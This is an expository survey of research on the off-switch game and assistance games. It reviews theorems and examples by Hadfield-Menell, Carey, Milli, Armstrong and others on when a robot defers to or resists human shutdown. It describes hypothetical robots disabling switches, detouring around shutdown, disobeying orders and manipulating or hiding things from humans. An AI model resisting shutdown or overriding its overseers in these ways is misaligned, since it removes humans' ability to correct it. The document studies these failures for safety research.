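| 0.5 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.77 |

The unsure robot still waits for the noisily rational human, but the more confident one disables the switch. Theorem 2 gives the reason in one line. For a normal belief,

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

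Here π′(U) is the human's responsiveness, or how fast the probability that she allows the order rises as the order gets better. C is a correction, in which she overrides the choice the robot would have made alone. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random, like the lightning. The added term is what it gains because her decisions follow U. For the robot with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 and the loss is 0.35, so Δ is 0.21. For the robot with a standard deviation of 0.5, the human's average responsiveness is a little higher, at 0.19, but the variance is sixteen times smaller, so the gain is only 0.05. The loss is 0.28, so Δ is −0.23.

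Normal distributions make the mathematics easy, but a robot's beliefs could have any shape. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the restriction. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability p₊ that the order is good, its average value e₊ if it is good and e₋ if it is bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in each case. With p₋ = 1 − p₊, waiting is worth

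p₊ r₊ e₊ + p₋ (1 − r₋) e₋.

Waiting is better than placing the order exactly when the harm she prevents by stopping bad orders, p₋ r₋ |e₋|, is larger than the benefit she loses by blocking good ones, p₊ (1 − r₊) e₊. (This is the form that follows from their proof. The condition printed in their corollary has a slip and can never be true.)

The more confident robot stops deferring at a much lower rate of human error. If the human errs equally often on good and bad orders, the robot with a standard deviation of 2 waits as long as she makes fewer than about 22 mistakes in every 100 decisions, while the robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 waits only if she makes fewer than about one in 240.

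They also show that a robot can be almost sure of the sign of U and still do better by deferring. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that the order is worth 1 but gives a 1% chance to its being worth −50. Placing the order has an expected value of 0.49. Waiting for the human's decision has a higher expected value even if she is wrong a third of the time, because she will probably catch the disaster. This robot defers because of a small probability of a very bad outcome, so a designer who worries about disasters should make sure that the robot's beliefs give them some probability.

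To use standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues replace the error-prone human with a rational one who, with some probability, wants the exact opposite of what is good for her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls the set-up artificial and objects that its robot doesn't learn the human's preferences, although learning them was the purpose of the assistance game. This is a fair criticism of the model as an account of learning, but the five-number rule holds whatever the robot believes when it chooses.

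### Uncertainty has a price

Because uncertainty makes the robot wait, a designer could try to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a modified game where a designer sells robots to customers whose values of U follow a normal distribution. Each robot gets a noisy reading of its own customer's U. The designer can program the robot to treat the reading as noisier than it is, which leaves the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies.

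Customers did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as Bayes' rule prescribes. Past that point, more uncertainty made the robot more inclined to wait but less useful to the customer, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is to be expected, because a robot that ignores what it knows about a customer can't tell which of many possible orders to propose, and her veto can only block a bad proposal.

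Designers therefore can't keep a robot deferential by stopping it from learning people's preferences, because it needs to learn them to be useful. As it learns, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer.

### When the robot can learn from something else

In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. The paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ends with the caveat that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

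In the table, waiting for the noisily rational human is worth 1.21 to the robot with a standard deviation of 2. Finding out U exactly in some other way would be worth 1.40, the same as if she were perfectly rational, so the robot would disable the switch if the investigation reduced its payoff by less than about 0.19. It might not need another source, because it could disable the switch and still watch whether she reaches for it. That would give it the same information as before but let it choose how to respond. With a standard deviation of 2, the robot would treat her reaching for the switch as good evidence against the order and cancel it, while with a standard deviation of 0.5 it would conclude that she had probably made a mistake and carry on. Either way it does at least as well as it would with a working switch. Uncertainty therefore gives the robot a reason to pay attention to the human,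 but the game doesn't let it do so without also obeying her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI developed this into a general objection, which they call the problem of *fully updated deference*. The most readable account is Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), in which the blogger Scott Alexander explains both sides and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.)

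Alexander starts with the case for deference. A powerful AI thinks that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against blue paperclips, so two possibilities remain. If the AI picks one, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half of the best score. If it lets the programmer switch it off, the humans will make what they want. Shutdown is therefore the AI's best choice as long as the humans, working alone, would achieve more than half of what the AI could achieve if it knew the answer. With a million equally likely possibilities, they would need to achieve only a millionth.

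MIRI objects that the AI can instead refuse to shut down, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make the ones they want. This gets it nearly the full score, reduced only by the effort of finding out. Shutdown is then better only if humans would do nearly as well as the AI, however many possibilities there are. If the AI can foresee that it will later know enough to act, it already has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off while it is still learning.

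The objection can be stated in terms of the off-switch game. Suppose the robot has learned everything it can from other sources, and its average estimate of U is now m. If it would learn no more from the human's decision than from the lightning, then waiting is worth p × m, where p is the probability that she lets the order go ahead. When m is positive, this is less than the m it expects from acting at once, unless she is certain to allow the order. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because it assumes that her decision reveals the sign of U. The robot may still be unsure about U, but that gives it no reason to wait, because her decision does nothing to reduce its uncertainty. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his exchange with Russell. The AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain.

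This kind of resistance isn't always bad for the human. If the robot's probabilities are correct, it overrides her only when she is probably making a mistake, as in the example of the car with the toddler. Resistance is dangerous when the robot is wrong in a way that learning can't fix. Alexander's example is an AI that cares about people's favourite colour but has otherwise settled on filling the universe with paperclips. When the humans try to shut it down, it asks their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. It had learned everything its design allowed, and none of that was a reason to stop. People want an off switch mostly for cases like this, in which the machine has the wrong goal and hasn't detected the error.

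### Russell's reply

Russell thinks the example is circular. He argues that an AI could be completely certain of such a bad objective only if its designers had given it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other preference has zero probability. In his proposal, the AI starts with a weak prior that spreads probability widely, and its beliefs converge gradually. Until they do, it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing.

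Russell also applies the off-switch theorem to MIRI's extra option, in which the AI refuses to shut down so that it can go on learning. He treats this as an action, that of doing nothing and continuing to observe. The AI should therefore announce it and wait, as with any other action, unless it already knows what the human will decide, in which case it is indifferent. If observing is completely harmless, Russell sees no problem with the AI doing it. If it might do harm, for instance because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the human might object, and the AI has a reason to let her.

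This is correct for a perfectly rational human, but the AI's reason to let her object can be very weak. If it thinks that continuing to observe is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it gains only 0.004 by waiting for her answer, and it stops waiting once she makes more than one mistake in 240 decisions. The more it learns about when its presence is harmless, the smaller that gain gets. Russell's reply shows that an AI with a broad prior would ask permission early on, but not that it would keep asking, especially if its model of people allows for their mistakes, as any realistic model must.

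The argument about the prior is harder to settle, and Alexander thinks the disagreement comes down to it. He finds Russell's position sound unless the AI can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct, in which case he finds Yudkowsky's sound. Russell adds that a prior could leave out people's true preferences and still do little harm. If maximising the closest objective it includes gave people at least 99.9% of the utility they would get from an AI that maximised the true one, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone knows how to state will settle on an objective so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

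Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky gives much evidence for these claims. Russell defines "0.1% different" by how well things turn out, so the good outcome follows from the definition. That leaves open whether a real prior would contain an objective that close. An objective can agree with people about almost every choice they have made so far and still go badly wrong when a powerful machine maximises it, as with Soares's animatronic dolls. Yudkowsky offers to find the flaw in any rule that someone proposes in English, but he doesn't show that every rule that could be written down has this flaw.

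Russell and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Russell compares learning preferences to writing an algorithm for square roots. A person can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but can write a method for finding it and prove that it works. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them, and that finding one would be progress towards an AI so well aligned that nobody would need to switch it off. But he argues that it would be no progress towards an AI that people can switch off when the rule itself is wrong. Nothing in Russell's replies contradicts this. The off-switch theorems protect the human when the robot hasn't yet learned enough about her preferences, but not when its way of learning them is mistaken.

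The two also disagreed about whether current methods could produce such a system. Alexander had written that nobody knew how to build one with the methods used to train modern AI. Russell pointed to programs such as AlphaZero, which use old-fashioned search, and Yudkowsky granted that people can train systems to pursue clearly defined goals in clearly defined artificial worlds. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built three years later fits both descriptions, since it planned by search and its possible goals were exact blueprints.

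### When the robot shuts down because it knows better

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, studied a more general version of the game. The AI acts first and may influence the human. She then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the AI decides whether to comply. The model allows the human to behave in any way at all. They call an AI *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever, given what the human has seen, shutting down would be better for her. They prove that an AI playing the assistance game is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

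- by the time it decides whether to shut down, it knows the human's values from what it has observed;
- its decision settles whether it shuts down, so that, for example, no copy or helper program carries on without it;
- the human never requests shutdown when she doesn't need it;
- it knows everything that the human has observed.

These conditions are sufficient, so an AI might still be shutdown aligned without them. An AI that meets them stops for a different reason from the robot in the off-switch game, which lets the human decide because it doesn't know what she wants. The AI knows what she wants and works out for itself when to stop, so it would do the same thing if she never asked.

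Carey and Everitt also show when a shutdown-aligned AI has to follow the human's requests. One condition is that whenever she might ask for shutdown, or might fail to notice that she needs it, the AI must think shutdown could be the better option. But an AI that knows her values and has seen everything she has seen usually knows which option is better, so the two sets of conditions rarely hold together. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

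Their main example illustrates the difference. A chatbot can manipulate a user into giving the opposite of the instruction she would otherwise have given, then do the opposite of what she says. The two reversals cancel out, so the conversation continues or stops as she would have wanted. The chatbot is shutdown aligned, even though it manipulates and disobeys her. Its reward depends on what happens to her, and here she gets what she wanted.

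If her preferences changed so that she wanted only obedience, the chatbot would score −1, worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. Carey and Everitt call a policy *obstructive* when a change in the human's values and behaviour would make the policy worse for her than shutdown. They construct a case in which an assistance-game AI adopts a policy that is shutdown aligned but obstructive. In the 2016 game θ never changes, so the robot has no reason to prepare for a change.

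Carey and Everitt propose a stricter standard called *shutdown instructability*. The AI must always comply with a shutdown request, make sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever she needs it, and never arrange things so that shutting it down would leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove that an AI that meets this standard leaves her, on average, no worse off than that baseline. But two of the three requirements refer to her true utility function, and they admit that a designer who had that function would have much less need for an off switch. The standard also allows some manipulation. For example, an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good for them.

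### A robot that the human cannot steer

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) describes a way for the human to lose control that involves no off switch. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot corrigible if the human can get it to pursue any of her possible goals, whatever it believed at the start.

In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The second, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human moves first.

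Suppose the robot assumes she builds as though she were alone. If she wants the first shape, she will certainly place her block at the side. If she wants the L, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. A robot that starts with probability b on the first shape and sees her place a block at the side should raise that probability to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the new probability is 1/3, so the robot still thinks the L is more likely and puts its own block on top. If she places her block on top instead, the robot finishes the L. When b is below 1/3, she can't get the first shape whatever she does, and making fewer mistakes won't help, because this robot already treats her as perfectly rational.

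Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot reason about a human who knows how it learns. If she wants the L, she loses nothing by putting her block on top, and she avoids confusion. So a human who thinks about the robot will place her block at the side only if she wants the first shape. A robot that expects this will read a block at the side as a clear signal, even if it started with a 1% probability on the first shape. They prove that when every goal has its own signal and the human loses no value by sending it, one round of this reasoning gives both players the best strategy for the whole game. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, which is much faster than the general methods. But many assistance games don't meet these conditions. In the office-supplies example, the human sometimes has to give up a little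 value in order to teach.

The proof applies to a human who makes almost no mistakes, and the test is a calculation on the block example with a modelled human. The new robot also relies on the human considering how it learns. Suppose that b is 0.2 and she builds as if she were alone. The simpler robot always builds the L and is right 80% of the time. The new robot gets the first shape right every time, but it treats her choices as signals even when she didn't intend them that way. It therefore mistakes half of the L cases for the first shape and is right only 60% of the time. If she does signal, it is always right.

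In the argument between Russell and Yudkowsky, the result also supports Russell's confidence in a weak prior. It shows that a robot can initially assign a very low probability to what the human wants and still respond to her at once. But if the prior gives the shape she wants zero probability, no block she places can make the robot consider it.

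## Robots with a wrong model of the human: two counterexamples from 2017

Two papers from 2017 analyze what can happen when the robot's method of learning the human's preferences is flawed. One is by the Berkeley group that designed the off-switch game, and the other is by Ryan Carey, a critic whose research MIRI supported.

### What a robot gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders. In each round the human orders one of several actions, and the robot then decides for itself what to do. Every action has *features*, which are measurable properties such as price. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and only the human knows the weights, θ. She is noisily rational, and nothing the robot does in one round affects the next. Milli and colleagues call the general model a *supervision POMDP*.

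They track the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it does what it is told, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns on average compared with simply following the order.

The coffee drinker from earlier shows the trade-off between obedience and value. Coffee is worth one point more to her than tea, and she orders it 73% of the time. An obedient robot brings her tea on the other 27% of mornings. A robot that has learned her preference makes coffee every morning, so it follows only 73% of her orders but earns her an average of 0.27 points a day more than the obedient robot. A robot that is still learning can disobey as early as the third morning. Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer coffee by one point or tea by one point. If she orders coffee, coffee and then tea, it still thinks there is a 73% chance that she prefers coffee, so it makes coffee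 on the third morning.

Milli and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The best robot picks the action with the highest average reward under its posterior, and on average it never does worse than an obedient robot in any round. It matches the obedient robot in every round only if its policy is to obey every order, which is the best policy only when the human never errs. Any robot whose estimate of θ converges on the truth eventually gains the largest possible advantage over an obedient one, and by then it follows an order only when the order is right. If the human is more error-prone, the robot can eventually gain more, but it does so more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence about θ.

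These proofs all assume that the robot's model of the human is correct.

### When the robot's list of features is wrong

Suppose she makes no mistakes, but prefers coffee to tea by one point in the morning and tea to coffee by one point in the evening, and four in ten of her orders come in the evening. The robot doesn't record the time of day, so it sees her ask for coffee six times out of ten, concludes that she slightly prefers coffee and often orders the wrong drink, and makes coffee every time. Obeying her would always have given her the right drink, and disobeying her loses a point on four orders in ten, so the autonomy advantage is −0.4.

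An irrelevant feature does much less harm. If the robot also records the weather, it may at first attribute an odd order to rain and carry it out. After more orders, it learns that rain makes no difference.

The simulations show the same asymmetry. In each round the human chose among ten options with random scores on each feature, and Milli and colleagues varied how many features the robot considered. A robot with extra features obeyed more than one with the correct list, but it still beat blind obedience and converged on the largest possible advantage. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage over blind obedience could fall below zero, which they call "rebellion regret". They recommend giving a robot too many features when in doubt.

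A wrong guess about how error-prone the human is matters less, at least for a robot that uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, with no prior. The noisily rational formula depends only on θ divided by β, so a robot that thinks she is twice as error-prone as she really is will infer preferences twice as strong and rank the options in the same order. This doesn't hold for a robot with a prior, because the prior also contains information about how strong preferences usually are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same scaling fact in a more general setting and finds that the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors about rationality cause little loss.

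After a single order, a robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood also obeys whenever some θ would make the ordered action the best one, and no robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient at that point. Milli and colleagues use this property to test whether the robot has the right features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds. For each of these orders, it finds the θ that best explains that order alone and checks whether it would choose the ordered action if that θ were right. With the correct features, almost every order should pass this check. If too many fail, the robot concludes that its features are wrong and obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate of θ. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

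However, the test doesn't catch every wrong model. If the robot records just one feature of ten options, only the options with the highest and lowest scores on it can be best for any θ, so orders that depend on other features soon fail the test. But if it records nine features out of ten, each of the ten random options is best for some θ, so every order passes. The test would also miss the evening tea, because an order for tea makes sense if she likes tea, and the robot never checks whether a single θ explains all her orders together.

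### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose model of the human is wrong because of a programmer's mistake. The human has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. She knows θ and orders the robot to take the better option. If the robot works properly, it obeys, and she gets 1.5 on average.

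In one game out of ten, the robot's reward formula contains a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. This robot believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever she orders. According to its formula, nobody would prefer the safe option, so it treats an order to take that option as one of the random choices it assumes she makes less than once in a hundred times.

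θ is 1 and the formula is wrong in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of games. Each of these costs her 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. She can never get more than 2 from any other game, so the other 95% can't make up the loss. If she gives the best orders she can, her average is

0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

She would do better not to use the robot at all.

### Adding an off switch, and trying to make it work

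Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, which has a value of 0, after the robot has chosen the risky option but before the outcome. This option alone doesn't change the result, because the faulty robot expects a value of at least 2 from continuing and so ignores the order. The 5% of games still end at −50.

Next, he hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, and this works. If she always orders the safe option and then orders a shutdown if the robot has taken the risky one anyway, a working robot gives her 1 and a faulty one gives her 0, so she averages 0.9. She can do better by using what she knows about θ. When θ is 0, she can order the risky option and let it go ahead, which gives her 2 whether or not the robot is faulty. This raises her average to 1.45, only 0.05 less than with a robot that never has the error.

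But suppose the robot can take a detour that avoids the stage where she can shut it down. The faulty robot expects her to order a shutdown only by accident. Even with a small chance of an accident, it could lose an outcome that it values at 28 on average, so it takes any detour with a small enough penalty. The hard-coded rule never applies, and her expected value is negative again.

The designers could give the robot a large reward for shutting down, so that it has no reason to avoid the switch. But they don't know which robots are faulty, so the working ones receive the same reward. Every robot then shuts itself down, and the human gets 0.

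*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on, so that it neither seeks nor resists shutdown. In Carey's simple version, the designers calculate this compensation at the point where the robot reaches the switch. If the detour would lower the robot's reward even slightly, it goes past the switch, and the human can get 0.9 as before. If the detour would raise its reward slightly, perhaps because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else, it takes the detour and she loses. The outcome therefore depends on whether a trivial side effect is positive or negative, and the same applies to a robot that could remove its own shutdown mechanism or hand the job to a helper without one.

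The designers could instead calculate the compensation from what the robot would get by avoiding the switch. Then the robot is indifferent between avoiding the switch and deferring to the human, and its choice is undefined. They could tell it to break ties by deferring, but the two options would be tied wherever she can shut it down, so it would never act on its own judgement there. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

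### Why the earlier theorems do not help

Milli and colleagues' guarantee, like the off-switch theorem, requires the robot's posterior over θ to be correct. Carey's faulty robot reasons from a wrong formula, so its posterior is wrong, and more orders will not bring it closer to the truth. He adds that a wrong prior would cause the same failure and a wrong discount rate would cause related ones.

The example depends on the robot considering no value of θ that fits what it observes. Suppose it also gave a 1% probability to θ = −1, where its faulty formula gives 2 − 52 = −50. If she chose at random one time in a hundred, an order for the safe option would raise that 1% to about 67%. The robot would then value the risky option at about −24 and do as she says. The sign error would cancel out, because the robot learns θ through the same faulty formula it uses to act. This supports Russell's view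 that a broad prior matters more than an exactly correct program.

Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values takes far too much computation, so designers will use approximations, which can contain their own bugs. He thinks a shutdown button shouldn't depend on all of this being free of errors.

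The obedience test would catch the sign error if the same game were played many times, because when θ is 1 the robot could never explain the human's orders for the safe option. But Carey describes an error that the test can't catch. A human repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one, and the robot's program treats the two as a single action. The robot sees her choose that action every time, as it predicted, so it passes the test. When the robot then starts choosing actions itself, it always performs the worse one. If the better action was to shut down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders.

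### Preferences and mistakes look the same from outside

Both papers give the robot a correct rule for how people act on their preferences, except that β is wrong in some of Milli's cases. In reality, the robot would have to learn that rule as well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it can't learn both the rule and the preferences from behaviour alone.

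They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Suppose a woman always orders coffee. She may like coffee and choose well, she may like tea and always choose the opposite of what she likes, or she may not care and order coffee out of habit. These three pairs of reward function and planner predict the same orders in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits everything it has seen leaves it with at least half of the largest possible loss.

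The usual response in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and preferences, and they find that preferring simple pairs doesn't help. The explanation that she wants to do whatever she does, and does it, is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. An explanation that reverses both her preferences and her planner is about as short as the sensible one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. The sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation, which takes a lot of information. For example, they mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more for chocolate than for wine.

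This last step is the weakest, because the sensible account being complicated doesn't show that a shorter one exists. If the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour works by modelling her actual preferences and biases, then the odd accounts are built on top of that program and can't be much shorter. Someone could use a similar trick in physics, writing the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and doing without laws, yet physicists still find simplicity a good guide.

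This reply doesn't rule out the reversed account, though, because a preference for coffee and its exact opposite are almost equally simple. A physicist often doesn't have to choose between two theories that make all the same predictions, but a robot that has to bring someone a drink must act on one of the two preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, and a robot would need some of these too. Looking inside the person might also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker with a hand that will almost certainly win. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, because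 he seems confident, that he has the better cards. In that hand, these opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could read the procedure she used would see whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, if they knew what each part of the procedure represented.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the result and suggests collecting behaviour on tasks where the experimenter knows the reward, then learning from it how behaviour relates to preferences. AssistanceZero's simulated human came from data of this kind, since the recorded players were building houses from known blueprints. The choice of examples supplies the missing assumption, but the method works only if people make the same sort of mistakes on tasks where the reward is unknown.

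### Taking control from an irrational human

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper applies the division into planner and reward to manipulation. Suppose the robot can change the human's behavior, for instance with drugs or propaganda, until she acts like someone who wants only paperclips. The robot is almost certain that she would then be acting against her real preferences, but it assigns a small probability, ε, to the hypothesis that she really wants the usual things if left alone and paperclips after the treatment. Her θ doesn't change under either hypothesis. Under the second, her fixed preferences depend on what has happened to her.

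The robot chooses what to make her want, so it can choose something very easy to supply. If leaving her alone is worth 10 and satisfying the new want would be worth 2,000, a 1% probability makes the treatment worth 20 to the robot. A fixed θ does not prevent this, so someone has to choose a prior for the robot that gives such hypotheses almost no weight.

If the human is irrational, the robot can do better without the odd hypothesis, by making her act as a perfectly rational version of herself would. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of Milli and colleagues' argument. Milli's robot improves on the human by disobeying some of her orders, and a robot with more power would improve on her further by taking the decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding the human as putting her in a situation where her behaviour serves her own reward function badly,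 and they admit that this doesn't capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. By this definition, a robot that fails to make her perfectly rational is overriding her.

### How accurate the human model has to be

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that the resulting error can be small or large. They assume that the data would identify θ if the robot had the right human model, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

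The negative result is a theorem for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any human model and any set of observations, there is a possible human who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose real θ is so far from the one the robot infers that the squared error exceeds half of the largest possible value. However, the proof constructs a very unnatural human, whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions the robot observed.

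One condition rules out such people. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. (More exactly, the log-probability of each action must be strongly concave in θ.) Then the average squared error in θ is at most a constant times the average difference between the model's behaviour and the person's, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error.

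Hong and colleagues then tested whether the relationship holds for realistic biases. They simulated people who underestimate the role of chance, people who care too much about the near future, and people who are still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft on to a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that took them for expert pilots would infer the wrong θ, the position of the pad. As the researchers gradually moved the robot's model from an expert pilot towards the real players, its error shrank, and small modelling errors never caused a sudden large error in θ. This is encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number. The researchers point out that some environments would turn a small error in the inferred reward into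 a large loss, so a bound on the error in θ doesn't limit the loss.

Other work suggests that the kind of error matters at least as much as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew which bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person heads for a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one, and the robot concludes that the two are worth about the same. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. Some of these errors do little harm, but in the worst case her choice is the worst, by her true preferences, of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot concludes that she wants the opposite.

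Results from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) infers what a person values by watching her try several options over 2,000 rounds. If the observer starts with a wrong figure for her initial uncertainty, its errors are largest early on and generally shrink over time. If it has the wrong formula for how she turns beliefs into choices, more rounds do not correct the resulting errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how little an observer can conclude without such a formula. If it knows only that the person's mistakes become negligible on average over time, it can work out her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the others. Assuming noisy rationality restores a general guarantee.

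Companies face the same question when they train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is the noisily rational formula for two options. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four possible answers in two groups, where people's choices do not fit the formula. By the paper's measure, people favour one group over the other, yet the best-fitting reward function gives the favoured group a lower average score. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that when the pairs are chosen at random, any departure from the model, however small, causes a jump in the number of comparisons needed to reach a given quality. Choosing the pairs more cleverly can bring the number back down if the size of the departure is known.

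*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β with the context, so that the system gives less weight to choices that a bias has probably distorted. This is a reasonable fix for biases that the system's designers know about.

### One small module, or five ranked scores

Carey proposes making shutdown depend on as little as possible. He wants a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else, with code short enough to verify rigorously. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when the system's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. He thinks it should be feasible to describe such a system within the assistance game, but he doesn't describe one.

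His examples show that the hard part is getting the robot's incentives right. A verified module can do the job of the hard-coded rule, but that rule worked only until the robot could take a detour. Whether the robot takes the detour depends on its incentives, which come from the part of the system that might contain the error.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to fix the robot's incentives by replacing its single reward function with five ranked scores. In order of importance, they reward waiting for the human's decision, leaving the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding changes that would limit what the robot could do later, and doing the task itself. The robot adds the scores together, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the less important scores can make up for failing to wait. The proof requires the task score to stay within fixed limits, but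 the score doesn't have to be correct.

This would deal with Carey's sign error. The faulty formula gives at most 54, so a large enough weight on waiting makes the robot announce the risky option and wait. When θ is 1, the human stops it and gets 0 instead of −50. The ranking also addresses the detour, since the robot loses points for any change in its estimate of the chance that the switch will work. Carey had ruled out rewarding the robot for shutting down, because then every robot would shut down. Here the robot earns points for waiting and loses them if it switches itself off, so a working robot still does its job.

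But an error in one of the top scores would be as bad as before. The paper proves that if the error in the robot's learned scores is small, the probability of a safety failure is also small. With the sign of the waiting score reversed, the error is so large that the bound on this probability is above 1, which guarantees nothing. Designers could probably check the waiting score by reading the code. The scores for the switch and for honesty are harder to check because they depend on the robot's model of the world. A robot that can't tell two actions apart, like the one in Carey's example, could get them wrong without anyone noticing.

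The approach also loses some of what Milli and colleagues wanted to keep. The robot can still propose things that the human wouldn't have thought of, but it never overrules her when she is wrong to stop it. The approach protects her only if she stops the robot when she should. The paper proves that a robot can meet the standard for accepting correction and still leave her worse off on average. To rule this out, the paper assumes that she always presses the switch when shutdown looks better to her, given what she has observed. In Carey's game, doing so is easy because she knows θ and can see which option the robot has taken.

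## Assistance games in which the human sees only part of the world

The human in Carey's game can stop a faulty robot because she sees which option it has taken. In the 2016 assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world. People who hand work to a machine rarely see that much. An assistance game gives the kitchen robot no reason to sweep crumbs under the fridge, because its score depends on the real state of the kitchen. But even with a fixed θ, a correct prior and a correct human model, the robot doesn't always show the human everything.

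Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, worked out when such a robot hides things from the human. Their *partially observable assistance game* (POAG) keeps the parts of the 2016 game and adds a set of possible observations for each player. What each player sees depends on the new state and on both players' actions. θ is still fixed and seen only by the human. A pair of policies is *optimal* if no other pair earns a higher expected reward.

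Optimal policy pairs are much harder to find than in the 2016 game, where only θ was hidden. Progress so far concerns the mirror case, in which the human sees everything, including a state hidden from the assistant, and the assistant sees only what she does. The assistant therefore has nothing to hide from her. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning methods for playing that game repeatedly. Over T rounds, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint plan would earn, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

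### What counts as interference

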